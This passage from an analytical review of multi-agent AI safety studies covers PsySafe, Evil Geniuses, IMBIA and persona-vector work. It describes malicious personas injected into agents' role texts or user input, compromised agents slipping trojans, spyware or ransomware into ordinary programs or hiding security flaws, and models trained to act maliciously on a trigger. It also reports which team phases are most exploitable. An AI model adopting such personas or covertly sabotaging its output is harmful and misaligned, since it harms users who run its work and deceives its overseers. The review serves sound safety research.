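Zhang and colleagues made a similar measurement in PsySafe, also on GPT-3.5. Under their strongest attack, CAMEL's process danger rate, the share of dangerous tasks in which at least one agent acted dangerously, was 96.8%. The joint danger rate, the share in which both agents acted dangerously in the same round, fell from 32.3% in the first round to 26.5% in the second and 24.4% in the third. It should have risen if compliance spread from one agent to the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that dangerous text builds up in the conversation until it triggers the model's safety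 training. Their results also reverse the order by team size, with MetaGPT's process danger rate lower than CAMEL's at 80.8%. However, the comparison is uneven because the CAMEL agents had three rounds in which to act dangerously and MetaGPT had one.

Harmful content does spread through teams of agents. *HARP* (2026), a benchmark that measures how harm grows inside multi-agent systems, includes a setting in which one specialist agent is compromised and the others use its output. With no defence, the average harm score was 0.22 locally and 0.87 across the whole system. A normal agent can contribute to that rise by trusting another agent's work, without becoming more willing to do harm.

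In other cases a team is about as unsafe as its weakest member, with no chain reaction. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) describes tests in which an attacker planted false text in a store of facts. When the orchestrators, the agents that direct the others, read the store themselves, they made only two harmful revisions in 1,080 trials. With one kind of forgery, the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the false version of 22 facts out of 180 when it worked alone, and an orchestrator that delegated the reading to Haiku ended up with the false version of 20. The experiment also tested delegation to a model as strong as the orchestrator, which separates the effect of delegating from that of using a weaker reader. Tian and colleagues had no comparable condition.

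### What else changed with the number of agents

Going from GPT-3.5 alone to ChatDev adds six agents, ChatDev's own instructions, a fixed sequence of work and many more messages. It also changes the attack text. Any of these differences could raise the rate of fully harmful answers.

The form of the answer also changes, because ChatDev is built to produce software and documents, while a single model normally replies in prose. Four of the twelve sample questions in the appendix ask for a program or code, which suits a software team. A grader may also be more likely to see "complete details" in a complete program than in a paragraph on the same subject.

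Format probably also affected the GPT-4 results. Tian and colleagues report that a content filter blocked most of the answers GPT-4 withheld, replacing the flagged text with a fixed notice. They believe programs and documents written by a team can get past this filter. If so, part of the 18-point gap between GPT-4 alone and ChatDev running on GPT-4 exists because the filter detects harmful prose better than harmful code. Asking GPT-4 alone to answer every question with a program would have tested this. The same observation is their main support for the broader claim that harmful output from teams is harder to detect, but they give only examples and no detection rates.

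The missing baseline is a more basic problem. To find out whether malicious roles do more damage in a team than in a single model, a researcher needs four rates of harmful output, H:

```
rise in the team         = H(team, malicious) − H(team, original)
rise in the single model = H(single, malicious) − H(single, original)
```

The published tables give only the two malicious rates, 40.28% and 15.28%. The 25-point gap between them equals the difference between the two increases in harmfulness only if the team and the single model are equally harmful with their original instructions.

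When the reviewer or the testing phase was altered, ChatDev scored zero, and none of the 72 questions got past a refusal. Most of the team kept its original roles in those runs, so an unaltered ChatDev would probably have refused nearly everything too. However, the zeros could mean that the conversation ended before the altered agent had a turn and that the researchers scored only what that agent wrote.

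### Later experiments with better controls

Nobody seems to have repeated the original experiment. Promptfoo's *Autonomous Agent Jailbreak*, an entry in the software vendor's catalogue of attacks, lists independent reproduction as undocumented. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that get past models' safety training, includes *Evil Geniuses* and notes that it is limited in practice because the attacker needs several agents, repeated testing and access to the target's role definitions. Other researchers have since filled some of the gaps with comparisons that use different teams and tasks.

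Qi, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Amplified Vulnerabilities*, tested all four combinations of single agent or team, with and without an attack. Their teams hold debates, in which agents with different roles discuss a question before one of them gives a final answer. The attack rewrites the user's request and leaves the roles alone. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. These are the average scores of final answers from GPT-3.5 on one set of harmful requests:

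| System | Plain request | Rewritten request |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Multi-Persona | 1.96 | 4.58 |
| Exchange of Thoughts | 1.65 | 3.31 |
| ChatEval | 1.11 | 3.13 |
| AgentVerse | 2.93 | 3.53 |

Every team gave more harmful answers than the single agent before any attack, so we can't assume equal baselines. The pattern was the same with GPT-4, but the differences were smaller (1.04 for the single agent and 1.18 to 1.64 for the teams). The right-hand column is less informative, because Qi and colleagues designed the rewriting to exploit debates and it had almost no effect on a single GPT-3.5 agent. An attack written for single models might have closed much of the gap. The original roles aren't always neutral either, since Multi-Persona includes a "devil" agent whose normal job is to challenge the other side.

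Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, kept the model, tasks and scoring rules fixed and changed only how the team was organised. None of their agents had a malicious role; the harmful requests came from the user. On 100 browser tasks, a single GPT-4o agent completed 10% of the harmful requests, and an orchestrator with one executor completed 5%. The rate was 38% with two specialists, 27% with three and 31% with four. It was 7% for four agents that worked without an orchestrator and could all see the whole task. The way the team divided tasks and information mattered more than the number of agents.

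Hagag and colleagues' coding tests come closer to ChatDev. On 160 harmful coding tasks, a single agent completed 9.4%. Four specialists working in a chain of design, coding, review and testing completed 42.5%, while specialists with the same jobs under an orchestrator completed 17.5%. The researchers suggest that the chain resembles normal engineering, so a harmful request looks like a legitimate specification by the time it reaches the later agents. The gap between the chain and the single agent is 33 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between ChatDev and GPT-3.5, even though the chain had no malicious roles. Some of ChatDev's gap could therefore come from the way it divides work.

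*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) also reports a test that adds the parts of a team one at a time, using QwQ-32B on 313 harmful prompts, again with ordinary roles. The attack success rate was 7% for the model alone, 16% with a role prompt, 19% with web access as well and 23% with long worked examples. It reached 42% with the full research pipeline, in which the model plans, searches and writes in several steps. The role prompt had a clear effect, but the largest increase came with the full pipeline. The 7% starting point may be too high, because elsewhere in the paper 7% is the rate from a search for refusal phrases, while the language model judge gives 0% for the same model and prompts. With 0% as the starting point, the role prompt would account for 16 points instead of nine.

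The effect of team organisation also depends on the backbone model, so the sizes of the 2023 gaps are a poor guide to newer systems. In the browser tests by Hagag and colleagues, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful tasks however the team divided its roles. Moving from a single agent to an orchestrator with two specialists raised the completion rate from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL, and from 27% to 42% for Llama 70B.

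## The same models and teams with and without a malicious persona

Frameworks differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a persona. A cleaner test runs the same model on the same requests with and without a persona and measures the difference in harmful output. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, argue that in an ideally safe model this difference would be zero for every persona and every harmful request. A persona could still change the style of the model's replies, but not whether it helps with something harmful. Measured differences range from slightly below zero to most of the scale, partly because researchers choose personas in very different ways.

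### Personas on single models

In an early measurement, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, gave ChatGPT 90 personas through its system prompt. They asked it to say something, usually something bad, about countries, religions, professions and other subjects. An automated tool rated the toxicity of each reply from 0 to 1, and they kept the highest rating from five replies. They also measured how often ChatGPT answered at all when a question called for a toxic reply:

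| Persona | Chance of answering | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| A good person | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| A normal person | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| A bad person | 0.96 | 0.62 |

The "normal person" persona almost tripled the chance that the model would answer but hardly changed the toxicity, so a persona can weaken refusals without making the answers much more toxic. The "bad person" persona increased both. When the persona was a real person, toxicity averaged 0.40 for dictators and 0.15 for businesspeople. The test is now mainly of historical interest because it used the March 2023 version of ChatGPT and measured offensive language rather than usable help with a crime.

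A much newer test starts from requests that are not malicious. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026), in *When Personas Become Harmful*, paired controversial topics with personas that hold strong values. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (harmless) to 1. It counted violations of broad principles such as respect for human rights and diversity, so "harm" here includes demeaning a group of people. The mean scores were:

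| Model | No persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.113 | 0.619 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.078 | 0.647 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.051 | 0.574 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.035 | 0.420 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.026 | 0.616 |

The comparison above uses personas that the researchers found by searching for ones that elicit harm, so these increases aren't typical of personas in general. GPT-4.1 wrote a first persona, and GPT-4o-mini replied in character. The first drafts usually didn't produce a harmful reply, in which case GPT-4.1 could revise the topic or the persona and try again. The search produced a harmful reply for 47% of debate topics and 55% of news topics.

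This selection can inflate the measured effect. For example, if 95 out of 100 personas raise the harm score by 0.05 and five raise it by 0.60, the average increase is about 0.08, but keeping only those five would give an average of 0.60. The selected personas still indicate what an attacker with time to search could achieve. They also worked on five models that were not used in the search, so they don't merely exploit a quirk of GPT-4o-mini.

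Three people checked 60 of the replies. They agreed with the judge on 93% of the replies it had labeled harmful. Among the replies it had labeled safe, they found harm in 24% of those with a persona and 4% of those without. The judge therefore missed more harm when a persona was present, and correcting that error would widen the gap.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, also used personas written to get harmful answers, taken from an existing collection of attacks. With these personas, their three models gave harmful replies in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% with the questions alone.

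*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate of what an ordinary persona does. It tests 25 personas based on standard personality traits, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness, without searching for the harmful ones. A few copy manipulative or narcissistic characters, and one is neutral. Each persona was a system prompt of about 50 words, and the requests were harmful. On average across the personas, four models gave unsafe replies in 17% to 32% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 17.3% with a persona and 3.3% without one, an increase of 14 percentage points. Lu and colleagues' selected personas produced increases of more than 60 percentage points.

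The averages hide large differences. On Llama-3.1-8B, a conscientious and agreeable persona had a rate of 3.8%, while a persona with only one unusual trait had a rate of 41.4%. Step-by-step reasoning gave only partial protection, as two models that reason before answering still gave unsafe replies in 15% to 18% of cases.

### What a persona changes inside the model

Researchers have traced these effects in a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. A persona vector is a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find one. The model writes some replies under a prompt that calls for an evil character and others under a prompt that calls for a harmless one. A judge discards replies that don't fit. The vector is the difference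 between the average activations of the two groups:

```
v = mean(activations, evil replies) − mean(activations, harmless replies)
```

Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model writes makes its replies more evil, with no change to the prompt.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from OLMo-3-7B after only 0.22% of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Those vectors still steered the finished chat model. Later training on human preferences weakened the evil trait but left its vector in place. A malicious role text therefore probably calls up a character that the model learned early and that safety training only suppressed, rather than teaching it anything new.

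The malicious persona seems to come from stories and other writing about bad people. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) links persona features inside models to web documents about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature made safe models give misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o that responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. In the version trained for ChatGPT, the feature is most active when an attack tells the model to play an abnormal character. Raising its activity produced harmful answers, and lowering it reduced them in models that had become misaligned.

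Lu and colleagues studied the default assistant persona instead. They recorded a model's activations for 275 roles and called the line between the average role and the default persona the Assistant Axis. The further a role text moved the model from the assistant end, the more often it answered a harmful question on the next turn, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the default persona makes harm possible, and the content of the new role affects how much. Preventing the activations from moving too far along the axis cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, which is evidence that the movement helps cause the harm.

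A malicious persona also changes which tasks a model favours. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a simple measure on Gemma-3-27B's activations to predict which of two tasks it would choose. As the normal assistant, the model scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. Under an evil persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher. This change in preference would help explain why agents with such personas add harm to jobs that don't call for any. Weaker refusals alone would not explain the added harm, because a harmless request gives the model nothing to refuse.

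Experiments that edit activations don't always predict what a role text will do. In *Persona Non Grata*, the conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest on Llama-3.1-8B when given as a system prompt. Adding the same traits directly to the activations made it the most dangerous persona, with unsafe replies in 81.8% of cases.

A supplier can also train a malicious character into the model itself, so that reading the role text would not reveal it. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to act maliciously when a short trigger appeared in the input and normally otherwise. Separately, they found that training on an evil character's answers hardly changed scores on a general knowledge test, so ordinary quality checks might miss such a character.

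### How PsySafe tested teams

PsySafe makes the same comparison for teams of agents. Zhang and colleagues collected 859 tasks, of which 659 are dangerous requests from public collections and 200 are harmless, half of them about code. They ran the tasks on CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and AutoGPT, with GPT-3.5 as the model for every agent. From AutoGPT, an early agent program, they took one agent that sets goals and another that plans and acts. CAMEL and AutoGen had three rounds of conversation, and the other two had one. In MetaGPT, they scored only the documents from the first three agents.

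The attack text has up to three parts. The first is a persona with dark traits, such as cruelty, dishonesty and disloyalty, that reverse six moral principles. The second pushes the agent to answer in character. The third, used for dangerous tasks, is an invented conversation that disguises the harmful intent. The text can enter through the user's input, the agents' role texts, or both, which is called the combined attack.

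To see how the process and joint danger rates can differ, suppose a planner and an assistant work on four tasks for two rounds:

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Both dangerous | Both safe |
| B | Only the planner dangerous | Both safe |
| C | Both safe | Only the assistant dangerous |
| D | Both safe | Both safe |

Tasks A, B and C each contain some dangerous behavior, so the process danger rate is 3/4, or 75%. Both agents were dangerous in the same round only in round 1 of task A, so the joint danger rate is 25% in round 1 and 0% in round 2. A high process rate with a low joint rate means dangerous behavior occurs often but rarely involves the whole team at once.

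### Results with and without the attack

The table gives the process danger rate first and the first-round joint danger rate second:

| Framework | Attack | Harmless tasks | Dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | None | 5.6% / 0.0% | 16.0% / 0.3% |
| | User input | 94.9% / 2.0% | 85.2% / 5.5% |
| | Combined | 98.0% / 40.3% | 96.8% / 32.3% |
| AutoGen | None | 2.0% / 0.0% | 31.2% / 2.5% |
| | User input | 99.5% / 30.6% | 76.9% / 25.5% |
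| | Combined | 100.0% / 51.0% | 97.7% / 13.6% |
| MetaGPT | None | 0.0% / 0.0% | 14.7% / 2.3% |
| | User input | 2.6% / 0.0% | 51.7% / 16.3% |
| | Combined | 57.0% / 2.1% | 80.8% / 33.4% |
| AutoGPT | None | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.6% / 0.2% |
| | User input | 94.4% / 60.2% | 97.0% / 74.1% |
| | Combined | 94.9% / 66.8% | 95.3% / 73.6% |

The harmless tasks give the clearest evidence. With their normal roles, the four teams almost never did anything dangerous. Under the combined attack, three of them did so in nearly every task, and chance can't explain differences this large. In one example, a request for videos to improve a website led CAMEL's agents to plan content that would mislead and exploit viewers.

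Subtracting the baseline matters more on dangerous tasks. AutoGen's rate was 97.7% on dangerous tasks and 100.0% on harmless ones, but the attack added only 66.5 percentage points to the first, compared with 98.0 to the second. Part of the 97.7% came from GPT-3.5 answering harmful requests in its normal role.

The effect of hostile text in the user's input depended on which agents read it. In CAMEL, the text reached the task specifier, which rewrites the request, but not the two agents that do the work. At least one agent acted dangerously in 94.9% of harmless tasks, but all agents did so in the first round in only 2.0%. Adding the text to the agents' roles raised the second figure to 40.3%. In MetaGPT, the attack through user input alone hardly worked on harmless tasks, and most of the increase to 57.0% came when the role texts changed too.

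Zhang and colleagues attribute MetaGPT's lower rates to its agents reasoning before they act, but they did not test this. MetaGPT's single round and fixed document format could also have lowered the rates. The joint rates are even harder to compare because the MetaGPT rate required three agents to be dangerous together, while the AutoGen rate required only two.

### Which part of the attack does the damage

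Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the combined attack, using AutoGen and a subset of 60 harmless and 65 dangerous tasks. On harmless tasks the attack text has only two parts, the dark traits and the push to answer in character, so the results separate them fully:

| Attack text, harmless tasks | Process danger | Joint danger, round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (full set of tasks) | 2.0% | 0.0% |
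| Push to answer in character | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Dark traits | 85.0% | 1.6% |
| Both | 100.0% | 50.0% |

The dark traits account for most of the process danger. The push to answer in character had almost no effect by itself, but together with the traits it raised joint danger from 1 of 60 tasks to 30 of 60.

On dangerous tasks, the attack without dark traits had a process danger rate of 38.5%, not far above AutoGen's normal 31.2% on the full set. A popular ready-made prompt for bypassing refusals had a similar rate, 40.0%, but produced no dangerous behavior on harmless tasks. Unlike that prompt, which helps users who already want something harmful, the malicious persona also harms users who don't.

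The researchers also varied where the full text entered:

| Where the text entered | Harmless tasks: process / joint | Dangerous tasks: process / joint |
|---|---|---|
| User input | 100.0% / 38.3% | 73.6% / 13.1% |
| Role texts | 100.0% / 16.6% | 90.7% / 4.6% |
| Both | 100.0% / 50.0% | 98.4% / 38.4% |

Changing only the role texts produced some dangerous behavior in all 60 harmless tasks, but both agents were dangerous in the first round in only ten of them. According to the paper's text, attacks on roles greatly raise joint danger, while attacks through user input barely raise it. The paper's figures for AutoGen suggest the opposite.

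Both agents had evidently taken on the persona, despite the low joint rate. They averaged 82 on a questionnaire for dark traits, with a standard deviation of 8, while normal AutoGen agents scored about 32. An agent with a malicious persona doesn't do harm in every message, so the joint rate can be low even when both agents have the persona. Because the team had no normal agent to object, the experiment can't show how well one would resist.

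The joint danger rates on dangerous tasks should be treated with caution. For the same combined attack on AutoGen, the first-round rate was 38.4% on the subset and 13.6% on the full set. The subset rate equals about 25 of 65 tasks, while the full-set rate would give about nine. The subset has equal numbers of tasks from each of 13 categories, which may explain some of the difference. The figures for user input on dangerous tasks also fit a total of 38 tasks rather than 65, so some results may be missing. Neither problem affects the harmless tasks, where the dark traits had by far the larger effect on process danger.

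### Agents that turn back from harm

In many runs, joint danger fell as the conversation went on. When the attack came only through the user's input, AutoGen's joint danger rate on dangerous tasks dropped from 25.5% in the first round to 4.7% in the second and 4.2% in the third. Zhang and colleagues call this self-reflection and attribute it to the build-up of dangerous text, as they do for CAMEL.

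There is another possible explanation. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the latest user message, and very little on where it was before. Hostile text that appears once, at the start, might simply lose its influence as other messages follow. One of Zhang and colleagues' tests bears on both ideas, because it inserted the attack text again after every message. These are AutoGen's joint danger rates under the combined attack:

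| Attack text in user input | Tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Harmless | 50.0% | 46.6% | 45.0% |
| After every message | Harmless | 71.6% | 61.6% | 73.3% |
| Once | Dangerous | 38.4% | 27.7% | 21.5% |
| After every message | Dangerous | 44.6% | 10.8% | 3.1% |

On harmless tasks, repeating the text kept joint danger high, as expected if the text's influence fades. On dangerous tasks, repeating it made joint danger fall faster, which fits the idea that accumulated danger triggers refusals. Both processes may occur. The influence of role texts should fade less, since an agent reads its system prompt on every turn. When only the role texts were malicious, joint danger on harmless tasks did not fall, starting at 16.6% and ending at 21.6%.

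Whether agents turn back in later rounds also depends on the backbone model. With Vicuna-13b, an open model, joint danger on dangerous tasks rose from 60.0% in the first round to 70.8% in the third.

A fall in joint danger can overstate the team's recovery, because joint danger falls even if only one agent stops. In one of the paper's CAMEL examples, the assistant had already answered two harmful instructions when it refused the third. In an AutoGen example, the planner proposed a deceptive website, the assistant refused, and the two then exchanged polite refusals. Later rounds like these count as safe, although the agents have stopped working on the task.

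### What the psychological test measures

Zhang and colleagues gave the agents a questionnaire with 12 statements about traits such as deceit and lack of remorse. Each answer scores 1, 5 or 9, so totals run from 12 to 108. Teams with normal roles averaged between 26 and 37, and teams under the combined attack averaged between 68 and 88.

The scores had a correlation of 0.41 with dangerous behavior, so they account for about a sixth of the variation in whether an agent acted dangerously (0.41² ≈ 0.17). Part of the correlation may also arise because the attack raises both numbers. The persona describes the agent as deceitful, and the agent then answers questions about whether it is. A high score is good evidence that the agent has read such a persona, which is how PsySafe's "doctor" defence uses it, but weaker evidence of what the agent will do. GPT-4 Turbo's test scores averaged 99.6 on dangerous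 tasks and GPT-3.5's averaged 83.3, yet GPT-4 Turbo's process danger rate was 30.8% and GPT-3.5's was 98.4%.

A raised score also does not prove that someone has tampered with an agent. In *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) gave five models with no malicious persona a different test of dark traits, and all five scored above the human average.

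### Differences between models

Zhang and colleagues repeated the combined attack on AutoGen with ten backbone models. These are the process danger rates:

| Backbone model | Harmless tasks | Dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 100.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.3% | 30.8% |
| Claude 2 | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.0% | 86.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.0% | 67.7% |
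| Llama 2 13B | 63.3% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 93.3% | 64.6% |
| Vicuna-13b | 98.3% | 86.1% |
| InternLM-20b | 78.3% | 58.4% |

Eight of the ten models were more dangerous on harmless tasks than on dangerous ones. The most extreme was Claude 2, which did nothing dangerous on any of the 65 dangerous tasks but did on 44 of the 60 harmless ones. When the task is harmless, the harm comes from the persona, so a model that recognises harmful requests has no such request to refuse. A test that uses only harmful requests could therefore make such a model look completely safe.

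Claude 2's figures aren't strictly comparable with the others because Zhang and colleagues used an extra prompt to get past its refusals. They also ran no baseline with normal roles for the other models, so the table shows danger under attack but not how much the attack increased it.

They conclude that larger open models are riskier because they follow the dark traits more closely. Results from the three Llama 2 models support this on harmless tasks, where the rate rose with size from 35.0% to 93.3%. On dangerous tasks, however, the largest model had the lowest rate.

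### The judge and the age of the models

GPT-3.5 also served as the judge, labelling each agent's behavior as dangerous or safe. One person checked its labels for the combined attack on AutoGen. The person's labels gave the same process danger rates as GPT-3.5's, and joint danger rates that were 1.6 to 5.0 percentage points higher. Matching rates can hide disagreements about individual tasks. The check also didn't include conversations with normal roles, where an overly strict judge would distort the results most.

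The process danger rate magnifies such mistakes, because one false alarm anywhere in the conversation makes the whole task count as dangerous. If the judge wrongly flags a safe message with probability *f*, and a conversation has *k* messages, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

```
false process danger = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ
```

A three-round CAMEL conversation has seven messages, including the task specifier's, so a false-alarm rate *f* of 0.8% per message would produce the whole 5.6% baseline on harmless tasks. AutoGen has six messages, and an *f* of 6% would produce its 31.2% baseline on dangerous tasks. The true baselines could therefore be much lower than the published ones, but false alarms at these rates could not explain increases to nearly 100%.

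The age of the models is a bigger limitation. PsySafe (Zhang et al., August 2024) tested models from 2023. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo, the process danger rate under the combined attack fell by 68 percentage points on dangerous tasks but by only 17 on harmless ones, so resistance to malicious personas improved much less than refusal of harmful requests. The 2026 results for Gemma, Llama and Qwen show that personas still raise harmful output in newer open models, but those tests used single models, so they don't measure the rate for a team of current models.

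## Software teams with compromised members

PsySafe showed that a malicious persona can do harm even when the user asks for something harmless. In a software team, that harm can outlast the conversation because the team delivers a program that people run. Someone who asks for a calculator and gets one that works has little reason to look for a second function that copies their files. In *Shadows in the Code*, Wang and colleagues measured how often agent teams deliver such programs.

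### How the hidden-function test works

Their attack, the Implicit Malicious Behavior Injection Attack (IMBIA), adds a secret task to an ordinary software job. Wang and colleagues took one request from each of the 40 categories in ChatDev's collection of software tasks. They combined each request with 12 harmful behaviors, which gave 480 test cases. The behaviors cover five kinds of malware:

- Trojans (three behaviors) send the user's input or private data to an attacker, or connect to outside addresses that may supply malicious files.
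- Spyware (three) watches the clipboard, keyboard or screen.
- Adware (three) forces advertisements on the user.
- Ransomware (two) encrypts files or locks the screen until the user contacts the attacker.
- A virus (one) copies malicious code into other files.

The hostile text contains a summary of the secret task, a fuller description and some hints about code. It goes either into a malicious user's request or into the role texts of compromised agents. The main tests ran on GPT-4o-mini.

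The agents needed little technical help, so an attacker who can change a role text doesn't have to know how to write the malware. When the hostile text contained only the summary, the success rate fell by 33% with a malicious user and 17% with compromised agents, but it still exceeded 54%.

GPT-4o judged the finished programs. Its agreement with human evaluators averaged 86.34% and ranged from 76% to 97%, depending on the behavior. The evaluators checked 407 programs, all made by ChatDev for a malicious user, so the check doesn't cover programs from compromised agents or other frameworks. GPT-3.5 wrote the 407 programs because GPT-4o-mini produced too few failed attacks for a useful sample.

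### Malicious users and compromised agents

Wang and colleagues tested ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse, a framework that recruits agents to suit each request instead of using a fixed set of roles. These are the attack success rates:

| Framework | Malicious user, normal agents | Ordinary user, compromised agents |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 93% | 71% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 84% |
| AgentVerse | 71% | 45% |

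MetaGPT was the safest framework against malicious users and the least safe with compromised agents. With 480 cases, the sampling error in each rate is only about four percentage points. Errors by the judge, GPT-4o, matter more. If it mislabels 14% of programs in every condition, each rate could be wrong by up to 14 points. That could explain the gap between ChatDev and MetaGPT in the right-hand column, but not the one between MetaGPT and AgentVerse. The right-hand column shows only the most effective of the seven combinations of compromised phases.

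Wang and colleagues offer a likely reason for the lowest rate in each column. A malicious user's request reaches only the first agent in MetaGPT, but the whole team in ChatDev and AgentVerse. With compromised agents, repeated group discussion in AgentVerse stops a malicious agent from controlling a whole phase of the work. ChatDev and MetaGPT finish one phase before starting the next, so an agent can control a phase alone.

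MetaGPT's order of work may explain why it did worst with compromised agents, which neither reason directly explains. The product manager, the architect and the project manager each rewrite a hostile request before it reaches the engineer, who writes the program, and this rewriting could remove the harmful content, whereas a hostile role text reaches the engineer directly. This is an inference, and Wang and colleagues didn't test their own explanations either. One test would be to send the user's request to every MetaGPT agent and see whether the rate for malicious users rises towards ChatDev's.

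Dividing the work can also weaken refusals among normal agents. In coding tests by Hagag and colleagues, a single GPT-4o agent refused 84.4% of openly malicious tasks during planning, while an orchestrator with three specialists refused only 13.8% at that stage. The specialists refused another 38.8% after they received their parts of the job, so many of the refusals came later. The share of harmful tasks completed still rose from 9.4% to 23.8%.

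### Differences between backbone models

Wang and colleagues repeated the malicious-user test on ChatDev with 13 backbone models. Success ranged from 42.3% for Llama-3.1-8b to 92.9% for GPT-4o-mini, so the main results come from the most susceptible model of the 13. The table shows seven of them. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two, and presumably consists mostly of programs that didn't run:

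| Backbone model | Working harmful function | Refusal or harmless program | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.9% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Claude-4-sonnet | 87.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405b | 78.3% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 69.2% | 7.1% | 23.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 63.5% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-16k | 62.9% | 4.8% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 42.3% | 9.6% | 48.1% |

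They conclude that more advanced models are usually more vulnerable. The three Llama models suggest that this is mainly because more advanced models are better at writing malware that works. Success rose by 36 points from the smallest to the largest, while the share of refusals and harmless programs hardly changed. The share of failed attempts at malware fell by 38 points. Gemini-2.5-flash had the highest share of refusals and harmless programs of all 13 models, at 18.6%.

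These comparisons don't cover compromised agents. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a team running on GPT-5.4, a much newer model. Several agents worked at the same time on real open-source code, each fixing a different reported fault. The compromised agent was instructed to fix its assigned fault properly and also to hide a security weakness in the code. It succeeded in 72% of 50 runs (95% interval 58% to 83%). The tasks differ too much from Wang and colleagues' to compare the two rates, but a newer backbone model clearly didn't solve the problem.

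### Why two studies disagree about dangerous roles

In *Evil Geniuses*, malicious executives and a malicious design phase did the most damage in ChatDev, while a malicious reviewer or testing phase did none. Wang and colleagues, also using ChatDev, found nearly the opposite. Compromising only the testing phase gave the highest attack success rate, while compromising only the design phase gave a rate close to zero.

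The two experiments differ in almost everything except the framework:

| | Tian and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | An openly harmful question | An ordinary program |
| Injected text | A harmful personality and values | A specific secret function |
| What they scored | Whether the answer refused or gave harmful details | Whether the finished program contained harmful behavior that could run |
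| Backbone model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
| Most dangerous phase | Design | Testing |

The user's request probably matters most. Normal agents can refuse a harmful request before it reaches a malicious reviewer, but they have no reason to refuse a harmless one, so the work always reaches the last phase.

The rest of the explanation is inference. A secret function added during design has to pass through the coding and testing agents, whose own instructions don't mention it. A normal programmer agent may leave out a feature that emails private files elsewhere, because it is plainly out of place in the calculator the user asked for. A function added during testing doesn't have to pass through any later phase. The injected text may also contribute to the difference. A harmful personality makes an agent accept a bad request, so it helps an attack most where a refusal would otherwise end the work,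 while instructions for a particular function help most where an agent can edit the code.

The phase names also don't show which agents work in each phase. ChatDev's programmer works in both coding and testing, and its chief technology officer in both design and coding. Wang and colleagues treated each of these roles as two separate agents, so their compromised testing phase included a programmer who could change the program after the tests. In MetaGPT, the quality assurance engineer writes the tests and the engineer writes the product. Coding was the most dangerous single phase there and in AgentVerse, where design and testing had similar rates. Across all three frameworks, the danger seems more closely related to an agent's ability to change the program late in the process than to its job title.

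To confirm this, researchers would have to run harmful and harmless requests with both kinds of injected text, in every phase and on the same backbone model, which neither group did.

Agents in senior roles can also do damage when the request is harmless. Huang and colleagues gave agents role texts that made them introduce errors into ordinary programming tasks. MetaGPT scored 22.0 out of 100 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. CAMEL scored 25.3 with a faulty user agent and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. These gaps are small, and MetaGPT's comes to eight of 164 programming problems, with a rough 95% interval of −4 to 14 points. Still, both systems scored lower when the senior agent was faulty, which is consistent with the idea that later agents will build a wrong specification because nothing in it looks out of place.

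The low danger of design agents in Wang and colleagues' tests may therefore depend on how obvious the secret task was. In *MOSAIC-Bench*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) found that nine coding agents produced exploitable code in 53% to 86% of cases when a malicious colleague assigned their work without stating a harmful aim. When the researchers made direct requests to four of the nine, the rate was at most 20.4%. A compromised product manager could assign work in the same way as the malicious colleague.

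### Why compromising every agent was not the strongest attack

In each of the three frameworks, compromising some smaller set of agents did more damage than compromising the full team. In ChatDev, compromising both the coding and testing phases was less effective than compromising testing alone.

That result is odd if the phases act independently. Suppose compromised coding agents insert the harmful function with probability *c* and compromised testing agents with probability *t*, and either is enough to make the program harmful:

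```
P(harmful program) = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − t)
```

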